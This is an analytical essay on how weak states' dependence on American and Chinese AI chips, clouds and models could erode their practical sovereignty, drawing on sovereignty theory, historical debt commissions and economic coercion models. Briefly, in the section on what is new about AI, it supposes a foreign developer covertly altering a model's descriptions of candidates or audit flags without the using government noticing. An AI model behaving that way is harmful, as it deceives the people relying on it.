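# Can weak states keep meaningful sovereignty against AI-empowered powers?

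## Weak states, and who controls advanced AI

A handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, hospitals and banks elsewhere use the same systems, mostly by renting them over the internet. When a government relies on a rented system to collect taxes or defend its networks, a foreign firm or that firm's government can change or cut off something the country needs. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that such reliance could leave a state's legal independence apparently intact while weakening its practical control over the systems its society runs on.

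### Which states are weak

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. The first label is useful, but the second covers both Japan and Fiji, and the difference between them matters a good deal.

A state is weak with respect to AI if it has no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and little leverage over states that have one. A state has leverage if it has something those states or their firms need and cannot soon get elsewhere, such as a rare machine or a very large market.

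A state's size is a poor guide to whether it can keep meaningful sovereignty. Singapore has only about six million people, yet *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the world's leaders in human and institutional capacity. It has no frontier AI developer, but its officials can judge the AI they are buying. Pakistan has about 250 million people and nuclear weapons, but neither gives it much influence over an AI company in California.

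A state can be weak in AI and still be well governed. Uruguay has working courts and orderly elections, but it is weak in the supply of AI. A fragile state, by contrast, cannot govern its own territory. Somalia's government has not controlled all the land inside its borders for decades, and it would have that problem even without AI.

Middle powers are harder to classify. Chatham House, a London research institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. Japan, South Korea and the larger European states fit this definition. Like weak states, they have no developer that can match the leaders, but they have leverage because they supply products that American technology firms depend on, which Brookings lists as chipmaking machines, silicon wafers and memory chips. Some countries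 could reasonably be called either weak states or middle powers, such as Indonesia, which Tanner and colleagues count as a leader in both physical inputs and data.

### Training a model and running one

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, computers work through an enormous body of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the model predicts the material well. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports that training one South Korean model with 519 billion parameters took between 1,024 and 1,536 high-end processors running for about 73 days. That model is not at the frontier, where the normal unit, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, is a cluster of 100,000 processors that costs three to five billion dollars and draws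 130 to 180 megawatts.

Running a finished model, which engineers call "inference", is a much smaller job than training it. The model calculates an answer to a question without changing its weights. A state that could never train a frontier model may still be able to run a good one. But each use costs money, and the largest models need expensive machines just to hold them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office server.

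The political difference between closed and open-weight models is who holds the file of weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents. Customers' software sends text to those machines through an application programming interface (API), and the machines check that the account is valid, run the model and return a reply. Customers never possess the model, and the provider can refuse any request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable machines can download it, adapt it and run it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group's survey of AI supply chains, points out that nobody can revoke a downloaded copy.

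Open weights also have limits. Developers often withhold their training data, so users can run and adjust a model but not rebuild it. Rhodium Group reports that some Chinese developers now require larger commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. A government that has no machines of its own and rents an open-weight model from a foreign cloud company still needs that company's permission for every request.

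### The AI stack, layer by layer

Analysts use the term "AI stack" for the chain of things AI depends on. They divide it into different layers, but in roughly the same order: minerals and energy at the bottom, then chips, data centres and the cloud services that rent them out, models, and finally applications. Data and skilled people feed in at several points. According to oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends.

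China is the leading refiner for 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count, and a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to open. Some weak states have ore, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo with its cobalt, but much of the power lies in refining, which happens largely in China. Electricity, by contrast, comes mostly from local plants and grids, so a weak state can have something to offer. Kenya, for instance, is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners.

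Chips are the hardest layer to replace. The American company Nvidia designs the processors used for much of the world's AI, and CNAS finds them in 45 percent of the national infrastructure projects it tracks. The other designers it names, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, are also American. The most advanced chips are made mostly in Taiwan, and the Netherlands and Japan supply much of the equipment. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make roughly 85 percent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Although these suppliers are spread across several countries, American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make with American technology.

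China's Huawei is the obvious second source of AI chips, but it has few to sell. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei has reportedly tried to place small numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Rhodium Group writes that those efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash.

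Data centres turn chips into compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. CNAS, and Woodward and Rogoyski after it, give the most widely cited figure, that 90 percent of frontier compute is in the United States and China. This figure rests on data that Epoch AI published in June 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, for a total of about 82 percent. The two methods count different things, and smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain, so the evidence supports only a rough combined share of between four fifths and nine tenths.

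Counting compute by location also understates the American position. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. Abu Dhabi has a $3.54 billion project within its borders that it calls a sovereign AI cloud, but the cloud runs on Nvidia chips and Oracle operates it.

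A customer can switch cloud companies, but it must adapt its data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to the new provider's system, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026). Rhodium Group judges that Chinese cloud firms are short of chips and will have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. Dozens of governments now have national programmes to build their own data centres and models, but a government that builds its own data centre then depends on American chips instead of an American cloud.

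Money explains much of why no newcomer catches up at this layer. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what the four largest spenders planned at the end of October to put into buildings and equipment during 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

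*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total may reach $828 billion with a fifth company included. Much of this spending is on AI, but not all of it. Fiji's government planned to spend about 4.8 billion Fijian dollars (a little over US$2 billion) in total in the 2025–26 fiscal year, roughly what the four companies Fitzgerald discusses spent each day in the third quarter of 2026.

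Models are as concentrated as compute but much easier to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China, though the August 2026 update of the CNAS index, their source, has "virtually all". By the measure Rhodium Group uses, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. But many companies already run several models side by side, and Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. A buyer that has fallen out with an American firm therefore has alternatives, though it may end up depending on China instead of the United States.

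Many countries make applications, and a competent local firm can write one, but it still depends on any foreign technology it runs on. Big American and Chinese platforms hold the largest collections of data, but a government has its own tax, health and land records, and the speakers of a small language are the main source of text in it. A foreign supplier can't easily replace these records and text, provided the state has kept control of them.

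Talent may be the slowest layer to build. Tanner and colleagues find that advanced AI researchers cluster in a few institutions and firms, drawn by pay and access to compute, and that several countries are losing the researchers they train. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that whether the United States or China leads in talent depends on the measure, but no common measure would put a weak state near either.

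### One ministry and its suppliers

Suppose the health ministry of a small island country uses an AI assistant that reads patients' complaints, sorts them by urgency and drafts replies. A foreign software firm sells the assistant, which sends each complaint through an API to a closed American model. The model runs on an American company's cloud, in a data centre in Australia. The complaint leaves the country by undersea cable and the draft reply returns the same way.

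The table lists the foreigners who could use a contract, a law or ownership to stop this service or read what passes through it. It leaves out spies and criminals, who need none of these.

| Who | Could they stop it? | Could they read the complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm | Yes, by ending the contract or going out of business | Yes, if complaints pass through its servers |
| The model's developer | Yes, by suspending the account, barring the country or retiring the model | Depends on its terms and on how the cloud company hosts the model |
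| The cloud company | Yes, by closing the account or through a failure | Often, since its machines process the text; encryption and contract terms can limit this |
| The United States government | Yes, by an order to the developer or the cloud company | Possibly, by a legal demand to either |
| The Australian government | Yes, by an order to the data centre | Possibly, by a legal demand under its own law |
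| Cable and network operators, and the states where the cable lands | Yes, unless there is another route | Mostly not, if the traffic is encrypted, though they can see where it goes |
| Makers of chips and equipment, refiners of minerals, and their governments | Not today; they can hold up replacements and expansion | No |

The ministry may have signed a contract only with the software firm and never dealt with most of the others. One company may also fill several rows, since the largest firms sell applications, models and cloud services together. If the ministry bought directly from the model's developer, it might still depend on a cloud company, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A contract with the cloud company also does not protect the ministry against an order to the developer. In June 2026, an American directive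 led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models, and customers who had bought them through the big cloud platforms lost them too.

If the ministry moved to a different closed model on the same cloud, only the name in one row would change. Marciniak points out that competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chips. An open-weight model on a server in the ministry's own building, with an application written locally, would remove every row except the last. The ministry would then need a few people who could keep that server running, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

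## Formal sovereignty and meaningful sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. In law, Fiji has as much of it as the United States. But a government can have that authority and still be unable to stop smugglers, collect taxes or refuse a larger neighbour's demand, so political scientists have split the idea into parts.

### Krasner's four senses and Jackson's two

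In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four meanings of "sovereignty". He gives all the examples below except Somaliland.

| Sense | What the state has | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| International legal | Recognition by other states as an independent equal that can sign treaties | Somaliland, which runs its own territory but which almost no state recognises |
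| Westphalian | Freedom from any outside authority inside its borders, in law and in fact | The Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe |
| Domestic | A government that its people accept and that can control what happens in the country | Zaire in the 1990s |
| Interdependence | Control over the goods, people, money and information that cross its borders | Somalia in the late 1990s |

Krasner thinks the label "Westphalian" is a historical mistake because the 1648 Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with a state's right to be left alone. The jurists Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel set out that right only in the eighteenth century, so Krasner renames this sense of sovereignty "Vattelian". The weak states of Latin America championed the right in the nineteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s.

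A state can have some of these kinds of sovereignty and lack the others. The Soviet satellites signed treaties like any other state, although Moscow had imposed their regimes. Krasner calls sovereignty a "basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Recognition alone is still worth having. Krasner notes in a magazine essay from the same year that it guarantees access to international organisations and sometimes to finance.

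Krasner also describes four ways a state can lose some of its independence. Its rulers may sign a convention, such as a human rights treaty, that commits them to behave in a certain way whatever other states do. They may make a contract, accepting some outside control in return for something they want. A stronger state may coerce them with threats, which they can give in to or resist. Or the stronger state may impose its wishes on rulers who are too weak to resist.

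A contract can be hard to tell from coercion. After losing a war with Turkey in 1897, Greece could pay neither its foreign creditors nor the indemnity Turkey demanded. Germany, France and private lenders pressed for an international commission to control the money, and Greece agreed when it became clear that there would be no new loans otherwise. The commission, with one member from each major power, took over the revenue from the state monopolies on salt, petroleum, matches, playing cards and cigarette paper, along with tobacco duties and the customs of Piraeus. Krasner classes this as a contract because the Greek government preferred it to going without the loans. One member of the Greek parliament argued that the arrangement suspended the country's independence. Krasner adds that a powerful state can sometimes make a weaker state's alternative worse, then offer terms that the weaker state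 is relieved to sign.

In the first chapter of *Quasi-States* (1990), Robert Jackson distinguishes negative sovereignty, the external rights that every recognised state holds equally, from positive sovereignty, the ability to govern and provide public goods. He calls the many former colonies that received negative sovereignty without having positive sovereignty quasi-states. In an earlier article, *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, he describes them as independent "largely by international courtesy".

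Weakness used to threaten a state's existence. After 1945, according to Jackson, it became a reason for other states to send aid, and quasi-states could expect to survive. Other states could grant legal independence quickly, but a country has to build its own ability to govern, which takes a long time.

Jackson's quasi-states lack positive sovereignty because their institutions are weak. A country with excellent institutions, such as Uruguay, might still lose control of what those institutions do if it depended on a foreign AI supplier.

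### Three conditions

Formal sovereignty is legal independence, which is roughly what Jackson means by negative sovereignty. Meaningful sovereignty is the practical kind. A state has it to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It can **decide** core public matters for itself, without covert manipulation from outside.
2. It can **carry out** its decisions through means that work.
3. It can **refuse** a stronger power at a cost it can survive.

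The core matters are who governs, what the law is, how the state taxes and spends, how it keeps order and defends itself, and which other states it deals with.

The first condition allows open pressure and persuasion. An ambassador who offers to build a port in return for a vote at the United Nations is bargaining, and the government can weigh the offer. But a foreign agency that runs thousands of fake local accounts before an election is interfering with the decision itself.

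A state can fail the second condition because its civil service has collapsed, as Zaire's did, or because a foreign company has switched off the software its tax office runs on. The third condition requires only that the state be able to bear the consequences of refusing. A country can get through a recession, but perhaps not a month without working hospitals or payments. No exact line separates bearable consequences from unbearable ones, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases.

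None of Krasner's four senses of sovereignty quite covers the ability to refuse. A state may have no foreign officials in its ministries because it never does anything its powerful neighbour dislikes. His distinction between coercion and imposition comes closer, since a state under coercion can still refuse.

Meaningful sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. Even the United States imports critical minerals for its chips, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*. They treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree. They model a government that divides a budget among data, compute, models and local norms, and chooses how open to be to foreign technology and partners, on a scale *O* from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full openness).

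In their model, openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), so each further step adds less than the one before, while every step adds the same exposure cost, *p*. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, it should open up until

(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*

The left side is the gain from a little more openness, and the right side is the added risk. Complete isolation is best only if the first step toward openness adds at least as much risk as gain.

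This is a sensible way to think about trade-offs, but it misses much of what affects a country's ability to refuse. The model's sovereignty score counts what a country has built. Exposure to foreign suppliers doesn't lower the score because the model treats it as a separate cost. That cost rises at a constant rate as exposure grows, though other shapes are possible, so the model doesn't capture the risk that a ministry with only one supplier could lose everything in a day.

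Influence abroad is separate from sovereignty. Bhutan could run its own affairs without any say in how other countries regulate AI. Influence helps when it gives a state something to bargain with, but a state without it may still be able to refuse other states' demands.

"Digital sovereignty" usually means control over the data, networks and software that a country uses. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) sorts claims to it by Krasner's four senses of sovereignty. Rules that keep data inside the country, for example, aim to control what crosses the border. Other projects aim to keep foreign views and languages from dominating. OpenAI's GPT-4 stated, contrary to Seoul's position, that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islets. This spurred efforts to build Korean models, which can give Seoul's answer but may still run on American chips.

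Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will define what the word means. They compare these deals with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource the country already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one. That difference puts the AI customer in a worse position. Governments that nationalised their oil kept the resource, but a government that seized a foreign data centre would be left with ageing machines and might find nobody willing to sell it new ones.

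### Four hard cases

A state can have meaningful sovereignty without military strength. Iceland has no army, but between 1958 and 1976 it extended its fishing limits from 4 nautical miles to 200 despite British opposition. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets loose, and Britain eventually gave way. Iceland could refuse a much stronger state because it had leverage over that state's allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which badly wanted to keep an air base at Keflavík.

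Finland during the Cold War is harder to judge. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union and had lost two wars against it. Finns kept their own parliament, courts and market economy. But in 1958 Soviet leaders disliked a new Finnish coalition, so they withdrew their ambassador and stalled trade talks, and the coalition fell within months. In 1961 the Soviet Union asked for joint military consultations. President Urho Kekkonen talked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, out of the request, but Kekkonen's main rival dropped out of the coming election during the crisis. Finland had meaningful sovereignty over its schools and taxes, but much less over its foreign policy and its choice of leaders.

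A member of the European Union (EU) lets a common court and other shared institutions exercise authority on its territory. Krasner argues that such states use their legal sovereignty to give up some of their Westphalian sovereignty. Under the three conditions this need not be a loss, since the members agreed openly, have votes in the shared institutions and can leave. Britain left in 2020 and withstood the harm this caused.

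Greece's experience in 2015 shows the limits of that reasoning. The European Central Bank declined to raise its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the banks closed. A week later, Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum. Eight days after the vote, their government accepted a deal much like the one they had turned down. Greece could have left the euro, but its leaders judged that leaving would do too much damage. The country had joined the currency freely, but by 2015 it depended on the euro too much to refuse the deal.

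After the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, Czechoslovakia kept its seat at the United Nations but had almost none of the freedom expected of a sovereign state. Within a week of the invasion, its delegation asked the Security Council to drop the matter. From then on, according to Krasner, imposed personnel and institutions dictated its policies. Its tax offices and police still worked, so it could carry out decisions, but it could not make the important ones freely or refuse Moscow. This is hollowing out, the loss of meaningful sovereignty while formal sovereignty stays intact.

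### The hollowing-out argument

The Soviet Union needed an invasion to hollow out Czechoslovakia. Some people fear that AI will let powerful states do something similar without one. Their argument has five premises:

1. A few states and their firms hold most advanced AI capability, and the gap lasts.
2. Other states come to need that capability for core public functions.
3. The need gives leverage to the supplier, and to whichever government can give the supplier orders.
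4. Powerful states can also use AI directly on a weaker state's voters, computer networks and armed forces.
5. Weak states can neither replace the supply nor combine against the states that control it.

If all five are true, weak states will keep their flags and UN seats while losing much of their practical independence.

The premises describe two routes to that result. Premises 2 and 3 are about dependence, which threatens a state's ability to carry out its decisions and to refuse. Premise 4 does not involve dependence. A country that has never signed an AI contract still has voters with phones and ministries with networks that foreign hackers can reach. A government that avoided foreign AI to escape the first route might make the second easier, because its defences would be weaker.

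The gap in premise 1 matters differently on each route, and could be harmless for most paperwork but dangerous in a conflict. If a downloaded model can sort patients' complaints well today, it will sort them just as well after American companies release something better. But a country defending its networks has to keep up with its attackers, and a model that was good enough last year may be useless against this year's attacks.

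People often accept premise 2 too easily. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft letters does not need the chatbot, since its staff can write the letters themselves. It comes to need AI when nobody on staff still knows how to do the work by hand, or when criminals' use of AI has made its old methods of catching fraud useless.

Premise 3 requires a supplier or government that is able and willing to withhold the service, and theories of economic leverage are meant to explain when this happens. Even then, a customer with another supplier has little to fear, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5. A state may be able to replace a model quite easily but have no second source of chips. It may also be able to share the cost of machines with its neighbours, if they can agree on who controls them.

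### Were weak states ever sovereign?

Any argument of this kind faces an objection from Krasner, who wrote in 2001 that the common view of sovereignty as something now eroding was "historically myopic". There was never a golden age of sovereignty, because only a few states, most notably the United States, have had autonomy, control and recognition for most of their existence.

The history he gives is hard to argue with. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, close to default, handed its salt and tobacco monopolies and several taxes to an administration that foreign bondholders controlled. By 1912 this body had more than eight thousand employees. Since the Second World War, the International Monetary Fund has set loan conditions on the number of government employees, subsidies for food and fertiliser, and taxes on beer and cigarettes. On this view, an American AI company with power over a health ministry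 has only the kind of power that foreign creditors have long had over weak states.

The objection is right that states were not free and equal before AI, but AI could still change something important. Greece was not fully independent before the control commission arrived, and it was less independent afterward. A state with only a little practical freedom also has more reason to worry about losing some of it.

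The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted how often states die, which she defines as formally losing control over their foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, though there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Her statistical study *State Death in the International System* (2004) finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945.

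The same study found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more, and buffer states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die. Weak states have also been safer from conquest since 1945 than they were before, which fits Jackson's account.

The low rate of state death is much weaker evidence about meaningful sovereignty. Fazal notes that after 1945 countries continued to interfere in other states but generally left their borders alone. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming any Hungarian territory. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed a few contested islands. If annexing a weaker state has become harder and controlling it has not, a powerful state has good reason to leave it formally independent and work through its government. We would then expect few state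 deaths even if many states had lost meaningful sovereignty.

The protection against conquest may also be weaker than it looks. In a book described by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, Douglas Lemke compared recognised states with "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory without recognition. He found that the post-1945 norm seems to have lowered the death rate of contenders more than that of states. Lemke studied only the developing world, and if he is right that Fazal's result does not hold up there, the norm has given the least protection to the states that most need it.

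Fazal's book *State Death* credits the norm against conquest largely to the United States, and warns that a change in American power or preferences could make conquest common again. The international lawyer Monica Hakimi likewise argues in a Columbia Law School interview, *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, that American military power helped secure the rule against annexation. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fazal's essay *Conquest Is Back* described the norm as "crumbling." A weak state that relies on the United States for both its AI and the safety of its borders has two reasons not to offend it.

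### What would have to be new about AI

If AI only gives powerful states another version of the leverage they had through loans, Krasner's history is enough to answer the question. For comparison, the Greek and Ottoman debt commissions show what control over a weak state used to involve.

Everyone in Greece could know that the commission existed and debate its powers, and a member of parliament could denounce it. By contrast, a foreign developer might change how its model describes a candidate or which taxpayers it flags for audit, and the government using the model might never find out. If such changes work and are as hard to detect as people fear, they would be a new kind of threat to a state's ability to make its own decisions.

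The Ottoman debt administration needed thousands of staff, and Moscow needed troops in Prague. If software can do much of the monitoring and directing, control could take little enough effort to be worthwhile in countries where it never was before.

The Greek commission controlled a specific list of revenues, and the schools and courts operated without it. If a government ran its tax, health, police and defence systems on one company's models, a single order could shut down all of them. Defying that company's home state would then do far more harm than losing a loan. How close any government is to this position depends on what it has bought and whether it kept a backup.

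Finally, Greece could, at least in principle, pay off its debt and end the foreign commissioners' claim on its customs revenue. A state that depends on a supplier's newest models cannot end that dependence with a final payment. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the leaders could pull further ahead each year, and leaving the supplier would become harder the longer the state waited.

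## How dependence turns into power over a state

Needing a foreign product gives the seller power over a state only if going without it would do real damage, nobody else can soon provide it, and the seller can bear the lost sales. Fiji imports its cars, but Japan could not control Fiji's foreign policy by refusing to sell it more, because the cars already there would keep running and Korean and Chinese makers would gladly sell it new ones. Economists and political scientists worked out these conditions for trade and banking, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

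### Hirschman on unequal trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had gained leverage over its neighbours by trading with them. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two percent of Germany's trade. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria and had little effect on Germany.

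Both sides can benefit from trade without benefiting equally. This was Hirschman's reply, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), to people who thought trade must be politically harmless because both sides enter it freely. A country that gains a lot from a trading partner has a lot to lose, which gives the partner leverage. Germany paid its eastern neighbours more than the world price for their exports, which made it harder for them to replace Germany as a buyer, though Hirschman did not think such generosity was necessary for influence. A cheap or free AI service for a ministry could have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

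Hirschman advised small countries not to let any one great trading country take too large a share of their trade. He also designed an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade is. In its modern form, the index sums the squares of each partner's share, so a country with a single partner scores 1 and a country with four equal partners scores 0.25. Competition regulators now use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

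### Cutting off and watching

Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at the networks that carry payments and information around the world. These networks tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that let one unseen guard watch any inmate.

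One of their two case studies is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about international payments. The United States has pressed SWIFT to help monitor suspected terrorists' payments, and it and its allies have cut Russian banks off from the network. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* counts the major cloud providers as hubs of the same kind.

According to Farrell and Newman, a state that wants to turn others' dependence on a hub into power needs both legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions and norms at home, such as laws that let officials give orders to private companies. The United States has both for at least some AI models, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed.

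A foreign power that spies on a weak state through the services it supplies, instead of cutting them off, makes no threat and loses no sales, and the state may never find out. If a finance ministry drafts its negotiating papers with a rented model, a foreign government that obtained the drafts would know what the ministry was willing to accept. This would weaken the ministry's bargaining position without interrupting any of its services.

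### A model of economic coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model the chokepoint effect mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (current version March 2026). In their model, one dominant power, the "hegemon", sells a service that firms in every other country use. Their main example is financial services.

The model has three stages. First, each government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms and cannot change them later. Then the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a firm that refuses loses access to the hegemon's service. The hegemon may demand money, a change in what the firm buys, or a political concession. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

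A firm gives in if

value with the service − cost of the demand ≥ value without the service

Suppose a bank would earn 100 a year with the service and 70 without it. The hegemon can demand anything up to 30, and in the basic model it takes all 30, leaving the bank no better off than if the service had never existed. A government that expects this has good reason to care about the 70, because that is all its firms will keep. A better fallback also makes refusal cheaper, so the model gives an economic version of the third condition of meaningful sovereignty.

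In the basic model, the hegemon deals directly with firms rather than with their government. Each firm decides whether to comply by considering its own losses, and ignores the effect on the country. Clayton and colleagues give the example of a European bank that agrees to an American request to stop dealing with a customer. A weak state's hospitals and banks could likewise accept a foreign supplier's terms one by one, before the cabinet had discussed whether the country should.

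The fallback is poor because of economies of scale. A payment system, for example, is more useful when more banks belong to it. In the model, the hegemon's service improves as firms anywhere in the world adopt it, while a country's domestic alternative improves only with use at home. Every firm that joins the hegemon's service leaves the domestic alternative a little worse. The hegemon can speed this up by demanding that firms use the domestic alternative less. It can also subsidise its own exports to keep foreign competitors small.

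Clayton and colleagues name AI among the industries where these forces are strong. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A developer with customers everywhere can spread that cost across them and spend the proceeds on the next model. The developer of a national model for five million people has to recover its costs from a much smaller market, and if users switch to a better foreign model, it may never build a successor.

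### A worked example

The hegemon's power rises much faster than its market share. A standard formula in trade economics, which Clayton and colleagues also use, shows why. If a supplier with a share *s* of a country's spending on some input disappears, the price index of that input rises by the factor

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The price index measures the cost of getting the same usefulness from the remaining suppliers. The number σ (sigma), which must be above 1 here, measures how easily one supplier can replace another.

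The formula is simplest when σ is 2. The price index is then one divided by a sum, and each supplier's part of that sum is proportional to its share of spending. Removing a supplier with an 80 percent share leaves a fifth of the sum, so the price index becomes five times as high.

If the economy always spends a fixed fraction *c* of its costs on the input and the price index rises by a factor *F*, the same spending produces only *F*^(−*c*) times as much output as before. The table uses σ = 2 and illustrative numbers that do not describe any real country.

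| Lost supplier's share | Rise in the input's price index | Fall in output if the input is 5% of costs | Fall in output if the input is 20% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3% | 13% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8% | 28% |
| 95% | 20 times | 14% | 45% |

When a country depends heavily on one supplier, modest diversification makes it much safer. If the input is 5 percent of costs, cutting the main supplier's share from 95 to 85 percent reduces the possible loss from 14 percent of output to 9 percent. Cutting the share from 50 to 40 percent reduces the possible loss by less than one percentage point. A government with limited money should therefore spend it on inputs for which it has almost no alternative supplier, rather than on those it already buys from several sellers.

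Clayton and colleagues are more optimistic than this. They write that a dominant power's leverage has already fallen sharply by the time its share drops to 85 percent, and that an alternative with a tenth of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. In the example, a country in that position would still lose 9 percent of its output, which is a severe recession. A second supplier makes refusal much less damaging, but the loss may still be large.

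A country also becomes more exposed as it uses more AI, even if it never changes suppliers. If its main supplier provides 80 percent of its AI throughout, the possible loss grows from 8 to 28 percent of output as AI rises from 5 to 20 percent of costs. This can undo the benefit of diversifying. A country that uses AI heavily and buys half of it from one source could lose about as much as a light user that buys nearly all of it from one source.

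The size of the loss depends heavily on σ, and any value for AI is a guess. Clayton and colleagues use about 1.8 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services together. If σ is 6, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share raises the price index by only about 80 percent, and output falls by 3 percent when the input is 5 percent of costs. If σ is 1.8, the index rises more than fortyfold. AI models are easier to replace than advanced chips, so σ is probably higher for models. The formula also assumes that the country has had time to rearrange its purchases, and replacing a supplier is harder in the first week than after a year.

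The relevant share, *s*, is the supplier's share of what the country itself uses. If a government runs everything on one cloud, *s* is 100 percent and the formula gives an infinite price, even if that cloud has only a third of the world market. In reality the government would eventually find another provider, but it would have no cloud service until then. Finding one is easier for a small country, because a supplier with too few machines to serve Indonesia might have plenty for Fiji.

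Cost shares can also understate dependence. Electricity is a small part of a hospital's budget, but a hospital without it has to close. An AI system that approves every customs declaration may cost little and still hold up a country's imports if it stops, so a government has to look at what each system does as well as what it costs.

Using several providers protects a state much less against surveillance than against a cut-off. A ministry that splits its work between an American and a Chinese model is protected if either provider cuts it off. But each provider can still read whatever the ministry sends it, so the ministry is now exposed to surveillance by two providers instead of one.

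### When every country tries to escape

In the basic model, the hegemon takes the whole gain from its service, so a government gains nothing by letting its firms use it, and the home alternative loses users when they do. Each government therefore bans the hegemon's service and subsidises its own. Every country ends up with a small national system, and all the countries that were trying to escape the hegemon are worse off than they would be with the shared system and no threats.

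Less drastic measures can also be self-reinforcing. When one country leaves a shared system, the system becomes a little less useful to the rest, so they have more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop," in which each government acts sensibly for its own people but ignores the harm to everyone else.

The hegemon loses too, because it has no power over countries that no longer use its service. In the model, it does better by promising in advance to take only a small part of what other countries gain from the service. Those countries then keep using it and are also better off. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have served partly as promises of this kind. They add that the promise has weakened, since China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have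 both used economic threats on a much larger scale than before.

Clayton and colleagues call complete fragmentation an extreme outcome, and their more general model produces only a tendency toward it. The basic model also fits weak states badly because it assumes that every country can make a usable alternative at home. That assumption is reasonable for Japan and payment systems, but not for Fiji and AI chips. Weak states mostly have to choose among foreign suppliers.

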